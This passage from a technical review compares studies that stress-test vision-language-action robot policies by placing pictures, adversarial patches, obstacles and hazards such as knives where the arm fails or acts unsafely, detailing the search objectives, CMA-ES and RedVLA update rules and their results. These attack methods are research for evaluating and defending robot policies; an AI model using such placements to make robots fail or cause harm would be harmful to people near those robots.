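These studies contain no such matched pair, but Zhang and colleagues report enough detail for a rough one. Besides the scenes where objects traded places, they ran scenes that moved a single object, and they don't mention anything taking its place. When a can of alphabet soup was 17.9 cm from its usual place and a box of butter was in that place, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the soup in 21 of 50 rollouts. In a scene that moved only the soup, by 17 cm, it did so in 9 of 10. This looks like a real effect of the distractor.

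The orange juice results suggest the opposite. π0.5 closed the gripper on the juice in 14 of 50 rollouts when the juice was about 26 cm from its usual place and another object stood there, but in only 1 of 30 when the juice alone moved a similar distance. It never closed the gripper on the salad dressing in either condition, with the dressing moved about 25 cm. These comparisons are inconclusive because the new positions lay in different directions, and some may be easier for π0.5 than others.

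There is good evidence that these policies return to familiar places, at least in LIBERO. It doesn't show that a distractor in the familiar place makes them perform much worse. None of these studies tested the two effects separately on the real arm.

### Obstacles in the arm's path

Placing an object across the arm's usual path avoids this objection, because the target can stay where it is. The failures are also easier to explain, since an arm that repeats its usual movement will hit the obstacle.

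In RoboPRO, Li and colleagues turned this into a procedure for placing clutter. A program picks random positions inside the volume that the arm sweeps in a standard demonstration, keeping the obstacles at least 5 cm apart. About 70% of the obstacles are tall, such as bottles and plant pots, because the arm can easily pass over low objects such as a stapler. The program varies the number, identity and position of the obstacles. Like LIBERO-VPro, it doesn't use a policy's failures to choose the next scene.

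The modest drops described earlier are far smaller than those from a blocked path in LIBERO-VPro, probably because the RoboPRO policies, unlike those trained on LIBERO, learned partly from demonstrations with obstacles in the arm's way. When Li and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 only on uncluttered scenes and tested it on 12 tasks of medium difficulty, its success fell from 71% without obstacles to 24% with them. It kept about a third of its success, similar to π0.5 in LIBERO-VPro (36.00 of 97.2 points).

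The contact data also suggest that the obstacles themselves are the problem. Between 27% and 37% of cluttered rollouts disturbed a non-target object, compared with 3% of clean ones, while forceful contact with furniture hardly changed. However, RoboPRO has no condition with the same number of objects placed outside the volume the arm sweeps through, so the results can't show how much worse it is to place objects in the arm's path than elsewhere on the table.

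Some scenes with a blocked path may not be feasible. LIBERO-Pro2.0 placed an obstacle in the path on its two LIBERO-Goal tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in 6.7% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in none. But after further training that included such obstacles, a version of π0.5 completed 96.3% of path-obstacle rollouts on tasks left out of that training, up from 19.8%, so nearly all of those scenes must have been feasible. This is better evidence of feasibility than a spacing rule, though it applies only to the scenes in that benchmark.

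### Where a search should begin

If the target stays in place, a search for distractor positions that cause failures should start along the path from the gripper to the target and on to the destination. One recorded rollout in the clean scene is enough to find that path. The search method RedVLA also starts from the arm's path. Placing lookalikes elsewhere on the table is a poor starting point for policies trained on LIBERO, but it may not be for a policy that relies more on its target's appearance.

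If the search may also move the target, the old place is an obvious position to try, but the score needs care. A search that rewards any failure will soon learn to move the target more than 30 cm away, where π0.5 rarely succeeds even on an otherwise unchanged table. It would then report a distractor position that had no effect. To avoid this, the searcher can run each scene twice, with and without the distractor, and maximize the difference:

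D(x, y) = F(target at y, distractor at x) − F(target at y, no distractor),

where F is the probability of failure, as before. D can be large only where the policy copes with the moved target by itself. For π0.5, that means some of the positions within about 30 cm of the usual place. For OpenVLA-OFT, there may be hardly any such positions.

The rule-based results are also a baseline that a search has to beat. The worst scene in a set is at least as bad as the average one, so LIBERO-VPro's same-place scenes put OpenVLA-OFT's worst-case failure rate at about 96% or more, assuming they are feasible. A search that is free to move the target could raise that rate by at most about four percentage points. With a blocked path, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in about a third of rollouts and LingBot-VA in almost half, which leaves more room for a search to find worse positions.

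## Eva-VLA: searching for the worst place to lay a picture on the table

In Eva-VLA, Liu and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the position of a distraction that most hurts a policy's performance. They also tested the same policies with the distraction in random positions, so the paper provides the clearest available comparison between average and searched placement.

The optimizer moves a picture that Liu and colleagues paint into the texture of the tabletop. Because the picture is flat, the arm can't knock it over, the gripper can't pick it up, and it can't hide the target from a camera. The results therefore don't show what a solid distractor would do in the same place.

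The big advantage of a flat picture is that nearly every placement gives a feasible scene. A competent robot could do the task exactly as it would on a bare table, unless the picture made the instruction ambiguous (a photograph of a second bowl, for example). Any extra failures must come from how the policy responds to its visual input.

According to an earlier version of the paper, the picture must stay at least a third of the texture's width from the edges, so that it remains in view and close to where the robot works. If that margin applies on all four sides, the picture can lie only in the middle ninth of the texture. The "random" positions below come from this prominent region, and a picture placed at random across the whole table would probably do less harm on average.

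### The score

For each position, the optimizer computes

L = −Σ cos(a_i, a′_i) + λ · fail.

Here a_i is the policy's action at step i in the unchanged scene, a′_i is its action with the picture present, and the sum runs over all N steps. The term "fail" is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise, and λ is a large constant.

The cosine of two actions is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they are opposite. A picture that changes nothing gives a sum of N and a score of −N, while one that reverses every action gives a score of +N. The minus sign is correct because the search maximizes L, and Liu and colleagues intend larger deviations to score higher.

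Early in a search, most positions cause no failure. If only failure counted, these positions would all score the same, and the optimizer would have no basis for choosing among them. The deviation term gives higher scores to successful rollouts that strayed further from normal. The bonus for failure keeps the optimizer from settling on a position that causes only a harmless detour. For every failure to score higher than every success, λ has to be larger than 2N, because the deviation term can vary by that much. With 300 steps, any λ above 600 would be enough. Liu and colleagues say only that λ is large.

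The deviation term is a rough guide at best, because it depends on how the seven numbers in an action are scaled. For example, an action might have a sideways shift of 0.1, a gripper command of 1, and zeros elsewhere. Reversing the shift moves the arm the wrong way, but the cosine between the original and reversed actions is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98, so the score hardly changes.

### How CMA-ES moves the picture

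The optimizer is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains the method in detail. It keeps a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) over the settings, described by a mean m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C that gives its shape. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a handful of settings from the Gaussian.
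2. Run the policy in each one and compute its score.
3. Rank the settings and keep roughly the better half.
4. Move the mean to a weighted average of the settings kept.
5. Stretch the Gaussian in the directions where those settings lay, adjust the step size, and start again.

An invented example shows one round. The mean position of the picture is (20, 20) cm, and the standard deviation is 10 cm in every direction. The optimizer draws six positions, each rollout lasts 200 steps, and λ is 1,000.

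| Position | Sum of cosines | Task failed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (38, 32) | 60 | yes | 940 |
| (32, 26) | 90 | yes | 910 |
| (26, 26) | 120 | no | −120 |
| (14, 30) | 150 | no | −150 |
| (22, 8) | 170 | no | −170 |
| (8, 16) | 180 | no | −180 |

The optimizer keeps the top three. With equal weights, the new mean is their average, (32, 28), so the next round's center will be 12 cm to the right of the last one and 8 cm up.

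To reshape the Gaussian, the optimizer measures how far the three positions are from the *old* mean: (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 6). The average of the squared horizontal distances is (324 + 144 + 36)/3 = 168. The same average for the vertical distances is 72, and the average product of the two distances is 108. The old covariance matrix had 100, 100 and 0 for these entries. Averaging the old and new values gives 134, 86 and 54. The circle has become an ellipse, with a standard deviation of about 13 cm along a line pointing up and to the right and about 7 cm across it. The optimizer will now mostly explore further in the direction that has just worked.

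The full method gives better settings more weight and uses a running record of recent steps to adjust both the shape and the step size. It uses the scores only to rank the settings, so once λ is large enough, increasing it further has no effect.

CMA-ES suits this problem because it handles local optima and abrupt changes fairly well, such as when a picture comes into view from behind a bowl. But Hansen says the aim of such a search is to find good settings, and that finding the best one is often not feasible.

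The bigger difficulty is noise. In the example, the failure at (32, 26) may have been bad luck, but the mean would have moved toward it anyway. Liu and colleagues use a variant with learning-rate adaptation, which *cmaes* (2024), a paper describing a software library for the method, recommends for noisy problems and for problems with several separate optima. Smaller updates let the luck of individual rollouts average out over many rounds. They don't help when all ten settings in a round fail. The bonus is then the same for all of them, so the optimizer ranks them by deviation alone and can no longer distinguish a position that always causes failure from one that did so once.

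The search tries up to 500 settings, 10 in each of 50 rounds, and stops early if progress stalls. In the paper's plots, the failure rate climbs steeply for about 20 rounds and levels off between rounds 40 and 50, so a longer search of the same kind would probably raise it only slightly. If each setting takes one rollout and each of LIBERO's 40 tasks needs its own search, running all 50 rounds takes 20,000 rollouts per policy.

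### Random and optimized positions

Liu and colleagues tested four policies on the four LIBERO suites. The only new one here is UniVLA, a VLA model that learned partly from internet videos that have no recorded actions. The table shows average failure rates.

| Policy | No picture | Random position | Optimized position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 33% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 21% | 56% |
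| UniVLA | 7.3% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 12% | 46% |

A picture on the table adds 7 to 16 percentage points to the failure rate at a random position and 42 to 57 at an optimized one. A tester who tried only random positions would conclude, correctly, that π0.5 copes well on average with pictures on the table, but would miss the positions where it fails far more often.

The policies also rank differently in the two columns. UniVLA fails less often than OpenVLA-OFT when the position is random, but more often when it is optimized. The failure rate at random positions is therefore a poor guide to which policy fails more at its worst positions. The reversal could be partly luck, since one optimizer run may find a worse position than another, and the two policies are only about eight points apart in the last column.

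Strictly, the last column isn't a worst-case failure rate either. It averages over tasks, and some tasks may have much worse positions than others.

The earlier version of the paper reports that, with optimized pictures, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 45.0% of rollouts in the Spatial suite, 47.6% in Object, 57.8% in Goal and 75.8% in Long. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors build up over longer tasks. The numbers fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that many Long tasks are like two short ones in a row. At least six of the ten require the robot to move two objects, and if each move had a 50% chance of failure, the whole task would fail 75% of the time.

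Liu and colleagues describe failures in which the arm oscillates, drifts consistently to one side or loses contact with the object. These are individual examples from OpenVLA, without counts of how often each failure occurs. The oscillation looks like the stalls described earlier, and drifting to one side could end in either a failed grasp or a wrong-target reach.

### Does the search beat random search?

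The random baseline doesn't quite show that optimization is needed, although Liu and colleagues present it that way. The middle column is the *average* over random positions, while the last column is the result of searching for a bad one. Any method that tries many positions and keeps the worst would beat the average.

CMA-ES should be compared with a random search that has the same budget of 500 rollouts. A tester could try 250 random positions, spend the other 250 rollouts rerunning those that looked worst for the policy, and report the worst. This might do nearly as well, because the picture's position is only two numbers. Five hundred tries are enough to cover a grid of 22 by 22 positions. If 2% of positions were very bad, 500 random tries would hit ten of them on average.

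CMA-ES should have more of an advantage when describing a scene takes many numbers, such as the positions and orientations of several objects. A grid with 22 values for each of six numbers would need more than 100 million rollouts.

### Widening the distribution

Liu and colleagues say they search for a whole distribution of bad settings rather than a single worst one. This matters in practice because nobody lays a picture down with millimeter precision. However, nothing in the objective rewards a wide distribution. The average score over a distribution can't exceed the score of the worst setting in it, so the ideal solution puts all its weight on that setting. The final Gaussian has some width only because the search stops before it has shrunk to a point.

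To test how specific the found settings are, Eva-VLA widened the final distribution for π0.5 on one suite tenfold. The failure rate fell from 75% to 17%, the same as for random positions in that suite. In the same test on object rotations, it fell from 98% to 18%, the same as for random rotations.

These results are consistent with a few bad regions on an otherwise harmless table, and they limit how large those regions can be. If the average failure rate over random positions is 17%, then at most 17/75 ≈ 23% of the combinations of task and position can have a failure rate of 75% or more, since a larger share would push the average above 17%. If π0.5 failed at its usual 4% rate on all the other combinations, the bad share would be about 18%.

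That is an upper limit, and the true share could be far smaller. We can't work it out from the tenfold figure without knowing the width of the original distribution. If that width was 1 cm, the picture may have to lie almost exactly on the bad spot, but if it was 5 cm, a person could easily put a magazine there by accident.

### Were the bad positions tested again?

A search that selects settings because the policy failed in them will also select some where it failed by chance. Suppose π0.5 failed 12% of the time wherever the picture lay. In 50 rounds of ten rollouts each, the chance of at least one round with four or more failures would still be about 70%. Reporting that round would give a failure rate of 40% or higher, not far from the 46% in the table, even though position made no difference.

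Rerunning the policy at the chosen positions with new random seeds and initial states removes this bias. Liu and colleagues do not say they did this, but they describe evaluating policies "using optimized parameters" with 50 rollouts per task, which sounds like a separate evaluation after the search.

The earlier version also gives standard deviations of 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT's failure rates with optimized pictures, and describes them as the spread across the tasks in a suite. That can't be right if each task had 50 independent rollouts. With a failure rate near 50%, chance alone would spread the tasks' rates by about 7 points, even if all the tasks were equally hard. Repeated runs of a whole suite of 500 rollouts would vary by about 2.2 points by chance, which fits much better. If the standard deviations describe repeated runs, the found settings were run several times,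 and the bias is probably small.

(The clean rates for the same policy have a standard deviation of 0.0, so they probably come from a single run or from published results. This affects the comparison with the bare table, but not the one between random and optimized positions.)

A fresh test would take little effort compared with the search. One hundred new rollouts at a single position would measure its failure rate to within about 10 percentage points. The problem of retesting extends well beyond this study.

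### Rotated objects and a moving light

Liu and colleagues ran the same optimizer on two other kinds of change, neither of which adds a distractor. One search rotates objects that matter for the task, and the other varies the position, radius and intensity of a spot of light.

| What the search varied | OpenVLA, random → optimized | OpenVLA-OFT, random → optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the picture | 33% → 71% | 21% → 56% |
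| Rotation of task objects | 56% → 83% | 42% → 68% |
| Light | 38% → 63% | 26% → 48% |

Rotation causes the most failures, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies' spatial reasoning is especially weak. But random rotations already cause many of those failures. Searching adds the most for the picture, where it raises the failure rate about 35 to 38 percentage points more than random choices do, compared with 23 to 27 for rotation and light. This is possibly because 500 tries cover the picture's two numbers better than the three for rotation or the four for light.

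The rotation results have a more serious problem. The search allows any rotation around all three axes, and Liu and colleagues justify this with the example of a knocked-over cup. Such a scene can occur, but the robot's task may be impossible in it. A robot can't put anything into an upside-down bowl, and a box may present only sides that are too wide for the gripper. An object that starts balanced on one corner will fall over, so the policy may never see the orientation the optimizer chose.

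Liu and colleagues do not report checking whether the gripper could still grasp the rotated objects. A search that rewards failure will favor orientations where no robot could succeed, because those earn the reward most reliably. The search reached a 98% failure rate for π0.5 on one suite, which would be expected from either such orientations or a real weakness in the policy.

In the widening test, π0.5 failed only 18% of the time with random rotations in that suite, so at least 82% of those rollouts had a feasible scene. Infeasible orientations must be fairly rare among random rotations, but they could still make up most of what the search found. Having a person steer the simulated arm in a few dozen of the found scenes would resolve this.

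The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the lighting search. If the spot of light is bright enough to wash out the target in the camera image, the failure is partly due to the camera. Of the three searches, only the picture search rules out most such explanations.

The earlier version of the paper also reports trials on a real arm, an AgileX Piper, using OpenVLA trained on real robot data. Across three tasks and 50 trials for each kind of change, the average attack success rate was 44.6%. That figure means little without the arm's failure rate in undisturbed scenes, because OpenVLA fails in almost a quarter of LIBERO rollouts even when the scene is undisturbed. Liu and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on the scenes their search found.

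### Positions under the objects the robot handles

Eva-VLA's results show that position matters, but not what makes a position bad. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a few positions directly in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They also used a flat picture that can't collide with anything, but theirs was a square patch 25 cm wide rather than an everyday image. They optimized its pattern using the gradients of FastWAM, one of the world-action models from the previous section.

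They laid the same patch in four places. Three were fixed spots at the lower left, center and lower right of the table, as seen by the main camera, and the fourth was under an object the task requires the robot to handle. Nothing else changed, and each policy had 400 rollouts per position. They made two versions of the patch, which gave similar results, and the results table shows failure rates for one. Cosmos Policy is another world-action model.

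| Policy | No patch | Three fixed positions | Under a task object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5% | 15–24% | 65% |
| LaWAM | 1% | 9–20% | 58% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 12–23% | 59% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4% | 14–25% | 51% |
| π0 | 7% | 23–50% | 76% |

For every policy, the position under a task object was 26 to 41 percentage points worse than the worst of the other three positions. The selection problem discussed above doesn't affect these figures, because Liu, Lin and colleagues chose the positions by a rule, not for the failures they caused.

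Eva-VLA then tested whether the robot fails where the patch lies. Six LIBERO tasks, all in the Long suite, require the robot to move two objects. When the patch lay under the second object, the five policies together completed only 10 of 300 rollouts. In 253 of the 290 failures (87%), the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so the patch mostly caused failures when the gripper was working near it. The wrist camera may be part of the reason, since a patch under the target fills much of its view as the gripper approaches.

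The experiment doesn't establish that pictures in general are most harmful under the target. The optimizer shaped the pattern while the patch was lying under task objects, so the pattern may be tuned to how it looks there, and this could explain some of its advantage over the other positions. To separate the effect of position from that of tuning, one would have to optimize a second patch at the center of the table and test both patches in both places, or move an ordinary picture between the same four positions.

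One control suggests that the pattern matters a lot. With an unoptimized random pattern under the task object, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 12.5% of rollouts, compared with 51% for the optimized patch. FastWAM was more sensitive and failed in 38%.

The OpenVLA-OFT result is also hard to reconcile with Eva-VLA, where everyday pictures made the same kind of policy fail 21% of the time at random positions and 56% at optimized ones. If positions were bad because they lay under the target, the random pattern should have done more damage than it did. Perhaps barcodes and photographs disrupt the policy more than random colors do, or the worst positions are not under the target. The two studies may also have used different picture sizes and differently trained copies of the policy, and selection may have inflated Eva-VLA's 56%. A map of where Eva-VLA's optimizer placed the picture in each task, with the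 target's position marked, would help narrow down these explanations.

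## RedVLA: moving one object until the robot hits or grasps it

The robots in Eva-VLA could see the picture on the table but couldn't knock it over or pick it up. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the *Seeing Is Not Reaching* team) used solid objects instead, such as a wine bottle or a kitchen knife, and moved one until the robot hit or grasped it. The black-box search varies the object's horizontal position but not its orientation or texture.

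### A cost for unsafe behavior

RedVLA maximizes a safety cost rather than the rate of failed tasks:

maximize E[J_C], subject to E[J_R] ≥ δ.

J_C is the total safety cost of a rollout, J_R is its task reward, and δ is the lowest reward that counts as success. Both averages are over the policy's rollouts in the scene. An attack can therefore succeed even if the robot completes its task, for example if it puts the bowl on the plate but knocks over a bottle on the way.

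There are three types of cost:

- A *state-level* cost comes from a single moment, such as the gripper closing on a knife.
- A *cumulative* cost comes from repetition, such as knocking a bowl more than three times.
- A *conditional* cost needs two events in order, such as turning on a stove and then putting a book on it.

Read literally, the constraint requires the policy itself to complete the task in the scenes the search finds. The search doesn't enforce this. Instead, people check beforehand that some robot could do the task in principle.

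### Three regions along the arm's path

A program records the gripper's path in normal rollouts, at 20 steps per second, and marks three kinds of region:

- *Grasping* regions are the places where the gripper switches from open to closed.
- *Vibration* regions are where the gripper bobs up and down. Within one second, its height varies by more than 2 cm and its vertical direction reverses at least three times.
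- *Transit* regions are where the gripper travels more than 5 cm in a second, outside the other two.

The robot may grasp a knife in a grasping region, knock over a bottle in a transit region, or repeatedly hit an object in a vibration region.

An annotator makes the first placement by hand, putting the object in one of these regions, running a stand-in policy, and nudging the object until that policy commits the intended violation. The annotator and a reviewer then check that a collision-free path still exists in principle. The "unrefined" scenes used as a baseline below have therefore already been through a small manual search.

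### One update, step by step

Next, the program runs the policy under test and picks an anchor x* from the gripper's path. If the intended violation is a collision, the anchor is the point on the path closest to the object. If it is a grasp, the anchor is the closest place where the gripper closed. The object then moves a distance α from its position p straight toward the anchor:

p_new = p + α · (x* − p) / ‖x* − p‖.

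Suppose the object is at (0.10, 0.20) m, the anchor is at (0.16, 0.12) m, and the step is 0.04 m. The offset from the object to the anchor is (0.06, −0.08) m, which has a length of 0.10 m. Dividing the offset by its length gives the direction (0.6, −0.8), so the step moves the object by (0.024, −0.032) m, to (0.124, 0.168) m.

If the object would overlap a bowl there or make the scene collapse, the program halves the step to 0.02 m and tries (0.112, 0.184) m. It keeps halving the step until the scene is valid, then runs the policy again and finds a new anchor. The search stops at the first violation or after ten iterations.

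The actual experiments used a step of 1 cm, so an object could move at most 10 cm in total. Smaller steps caused fewer violations, and steps above 5 cm produced many more invalid scenes.

The update assumes that an object does more harm closer to the arm's path. Zhang and colleagues call this gradient ascent, but the update doesn't estimate a gradient. The assumption is sensible for collisions, and it explains why ten iterations can be enough, whereas Eva-VLA's optimizer tries up to 500 settings. But the search is unlikely to find an object that causes failures from a distance, such as a can at the edge of the table that draws the gripper away from its target.

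### Attack success within ten iterations

The experiments used OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 and two versions of VLA-Adapter, a lightweight VLA model, all fine-tuned on LIBERO. They covered 135 scenarios in ten groups, with ten trials per scenario. The table gives attack success rates. The columns for each type of cost are averages over the groups of that type.

| Policy | State-level | Cumulative | Conditional | All ten groups |
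|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95% | 86% | 26% | 64.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 88% | 89% | 90.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 94% | 97% | 82% | 89.9% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 96% | 95% | 86% | 91.6% |
| π0 | 97% | 98% | 87% | 93.2% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 95.5% |

Without the hazards, π0 committed a violation in only 0.5% of rollouts. This control is weak for some scenarios, such as those where the violation is grasping a knife, because removing the knife makes the violation impossible.

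Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks succeed more often against more capable policies. OpenVLA-OFT is more capable than OpenVLA, for instance, completing 97.1% of normal tasks rather than 76.5%. But the two are equally unsafe in the state-level scenarios, and most of the gap in attack success comes from the conditional ones. To put a book on a hot stove, a robot must first turn on the stove, and a weak policy may not get that far. Averaging by group also exaggerates the gap, because only 14 of the 135 scenarios are conditional but they make up four of the ten groups. If every scenario counts equally, attack success is about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5.

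Few violations came from a policy that had broken down completely. The robot committed a violation without interacting with any task-relevant object in only 1% to 3% of rollouts. It both completed the task and committed the violation in 36% (OpenVLA) to 64% (π0.5) of all rollouts.

### What happens when the scenes run again

The search stops at the first violation, so a trial counts as an attack success if any of its rollouts contains one. These rates therefore don't measure the chance of a violation in a scene that the search found. A robot with a 50% chance of knocking over a bottle on each attempt would do so at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, even if nobody moved the bottle.

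A separate test of transfer between policies gives the rates on a rerun. The refined scenes in this table were found on the same policy being tested.

| Policy | Placed by hand, one trial | Placed by hand, at least once in five | Refined, one trial | Refined, at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 38.7% | 49.0% | 45.9% | 63.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 46.9% | 55.1% | 70.5% | 85.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 42.2% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
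| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 43.3% | 50.2% | 69.5% | 80.5% |
| π0 | 56.7% | 82.6% | 57.8% | 89.3% |
| π0.5 | 57.0% | 80.4% | 59.3% | 87.7% |

For OpenVLA-OFT and the two VLA-Adapters, refinement clearly works, adding 22 to 26 percentage points to the rate in a single trial. For π0 and π0.5 it adds only one or two points. Both policies generate their movements from random noise, and in more than 80% of the hand-placed scenes they committed the violation at least once in five tries. Much of their 93% to 95% attack success therefore seems to come from trying repeatedly rather than from moving the object. (The comparison is rough, because the two tests may weight the scenarios differently.)

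The search could avoid this problem by running each scene several times and continuing to move the object until the violation became frequent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the transfer test that refinement picks up features specific to each model. OpenVLA-OFT's results give this some support. It committed the violation in 70.5% of single trials in scenes refined on it and in 64% to 68% of trials in scenes refined on other policies. But π0.5 committed it in 59.3% of trials in its own scenes and in 59% to 65% in the others. The policies learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations and probably follow similar paths, so an object in the way of one is often in the way of the rest.

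In an ablation on π0, the chosen starting positions did consistently better than random ones, while the object's starting orientation mattered little. Most of the gain from refinement came in the first six iterations. Neither RedVLA nor Eva-VLA compares its method with random search using the same number of rollouts.

### When the policy turns to the added object

In one conditional group, the instruction was to turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it, and none of the six policies completed the task. Five policies instead turned on the stove and put a different object on it, such as a mug or a carton of milk, in 80% to 97% of trials. OpenVLA did so in 23%. These are clear wrong-target reaches, although the group has only three scenarios, or 30 trials per policy.

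It is less clear that the added object attracted the gripper. In a published example from another group, the fire hazards, an annotator replaced the moka pot with a black book at the spot where the gripper normally grasps the pot. As in LIBERO-VPro's same-place test, there is no control with that spot left empty, so the robot may have mistaken the book for the pot or moved to the usual spot regardless of what was there. If the annotators built the three zero-success scenarios the same way, those results are equally ambiguous.

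Tests with altered instructions suggest that habit plays a large part. Across all the scenarios, π0's attack success was still 85% when random characters replaced the instruction and 82% when the instruction was empty. A robot with no instruction can't be mistaking a mug for the object it was told to fetch. However, these averages include collisions, which mistaken identity was unlikely to have caused anyway, so they don't show which explanation is right for the stove scenarios.

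### Does the task stay feasible?

If the search moves only an added object, the target and its destination stay in place. This avoids the worst problem with Eva-VLA's rotated objects, but it doesn't guarantee that the task is still possible.

The annotators checked for a free path before refinement. After that, the program checks only that objects don't overlap and that the scene doesn't collapse, so a bottle that started beside the arm's path may end up in the middle of it. This is probably a minor problem for most collisions, because the object moves at most 10 cm and the arm can often go over or around a single bottle.

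Grasps are a bigger concern. The update moves the object toward where the gripper closes, which is usually at the target. In the published examples, one knife lies across the rim of a bowl and another on top of a block of cream cheese. A careful robot might have to move the knife before picking up the cheese, but grasping the knife counts as a violation, so the task may be impossible to complete without committing one.

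Some scenarios don't follow the one-added-object rule. The hazards include plates placed at the destination "to obstruct task completion" and target objects moved gradually out of the robot's reach. In one example, an open bottom drawer kept the robot from opening the middle one, and the arm kept pushing with a force of more than 100 newtons. That is unsafe whether or not the task is feasible, but failing to stop when a task is blocked is a different fault from failing at a feasible task. Scenarios like these may explain why policies completed only 3% to 37% of tasks in the cumulative robot-damage group.

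Task success was much higher in the state-level groups, at 48% to 85%, so most of those tasks were possible. But π0.5 avoided the violation in only about 5% of all its rollouts, so its successes don't show that the tasks could usually be done safely.

The tests on a real Franka arm did not refine the object placements. The experimenters put a knife on top of the target and stood cups along the arm's path, in three tasks that π0 and π0.5 normally completed more than 90% of the time. The attacks succeeded in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. These results confirm that the policies don't stop for a knife on a real table. They are weak evidence about the search, and a knife lying on a target such as a carrot is hard for any robot to avoid.

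### Deceived vision or missing avoidance

An arm might hit a bottle for two reasons. The bottle may change the camera image enough to send the arm the wrong way, as a flat picture can. Or the arm may make its usual movement and hit a bottle that is in the way, in which case it would hit an invisible bottle just as often.

In several examples of attention maps in RedVLA, π0 and π0.5 attended to the knife for nearly the whole rollout before or while grasping it, but attended little to the wine bottles they knocked over. This would fit the explanation that the knives deceived the policies' vision, while the policies lacked the ability to avoid the bottles. But these are individual rollouts, and attention doesn't establish what caused the failures.

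Experiments on SafeLIBERO provide better evidence. Hu, Liu and colleagues (*VLSA*, 2025) built this benchmark by adding everyday obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or across the arm's path, without searching for placements. They point out that the arm rarely collides with objects in the original LIBERO, so policies trained on it have had little chance to learn to avoid them.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Already Knows* that π0.5 touched the obstacle in 64.5% to 95% of SafeLIBERO episodes, depending on the tasks and the obstacle's position. So a simple placement rule can cause collisions nearly as often as RedVLA's search does, at least in some scenes.

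They then left the policy unchanged and corrected its commands with a filter. Let h be a safety margin, roughly the gap between the gripper and the obstacle. At each step the filter requires

h_next ≥ (1 − γ) · h,

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2 and the gap is 10 cm, the gripper may come no closer than 8 cm in the next step. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted.

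When the simulator supplied the obstacle positions, the filter reduced collisions to between 4% and 36%. Task success rose in seven of the eight combinations of task suite and obstacle position. It rose from 51% to 89.5% in the Goal suite with the obstacle near the target. Keeping the gripper away from the obstacle would not have helped this much if the obstacle had caused π0.5 to mislocate the target, so many of the failures without the filter are better explained by a lack of obstacle avoidance. The evidence for this is weaker in the Long suite, where success rose by only one or two percentage points.

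The filter also provides evidence, which RedVLA lacks, that the robot could complete the task safely. With the filter, the share of episodes completed without touching the obstacle rose from 5–29% to 37–82%, so a safe path existed in many of the scenes where π0.5 had collided.

Park and colleagues also found that a single attention head (one of the network's many small units for distributing attention) usually pointed to the object π0.5 was reaching for. A second version of the filter used this head to tell the target from the obstacles and still prevented most collisions. This suggests that the policy often has the right target even when its arm is on course to hit something else.

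It is unclear whether π0.5 lacks the ability to go around an obstacle or the ability to judge how far away it is. *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that most VLA models have to infer depth and free space from flat images. The filter supplies both the obstacle's position and the avoidance, so its success doesn't show which one was missing. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) also takes obstacle positions from the simulator, to study control apart from perception, so it doesn't answer the question either.

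Some recorded collisions may not be real, because simulators often detect contact using simplified shapes that can touch when the visible objects don't. *VLPSA* (2026) separates these false contacts from real ones on SafeLIBERO and still reports high collision rates for π0.5.

A simulator could separate failures where the bottle misleads the policy from failures where it blocks the arm. Each scene would run with a visible bottle that the arm passes through, then with a solid bottle that the cameras can't see. Failures caused by the visible bottle would come from vision alone. If the arm hit the invisible bottle as often as an ordinary one, seeing the bottle wouldn't be helping the policy avoid it. None of these studies includes both conditions.

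### Blocking a motion planner

Unlike a learned policy, a classical motion planner computes a path for the arm from a three-dimensional model of the robot and its surroundings, checking for collisions along the way. As long as the model is accurate, unusual textures don't affect the planner, and it fails only when obstacles leave no path it can find.

In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) search for such obstacles without running the planner. They sample 15,000 collision-free poses of the arm and divide the workspace into 2 cm cubes. Each pose adds weight to every cube the arm occupies, and adds more if the arm can move freely and has plenty of clearance. They then add 5 cm boxes one at a time, each where it covers the most remaining weight. The boxes must stay near the route from start to goal but at least 10 cm from either end.

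The tests covered three planners in three scenes, with 500 runs per condition and five seconds per run. With five boxes at random positions, the planners found a path in 73% to 99% of runs. When the search placed the boxes, they found a path in 22% to 65% of runs with three boxes and in none with five.

This search has the opposite aim to RedVLA's. RedVLA is supposed to keep the task feasible, while Tang and colleagues count an attack as successful when no path remains. If no path exists, the planner is right to report failure. (Five seconds of unsuccessful planning doesn't prove that there is no path, although 500 failures out of 500 suggest that any remaining path is very narrow.)

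The same boxes also made VLA models fail. With five random boxes, OpenVLA succeeded in 43% of runs and π0.5 in 52%, but with five chosen boxes neither ever succeeded. The planners failed with five chosen boxes too, so the results with three are more informative about the policies. OpenVLA succeeded in none of those runs and π0.5 in 14%, both below the planners' range. If the scenes were comparable, the policies often failed where a path existed.

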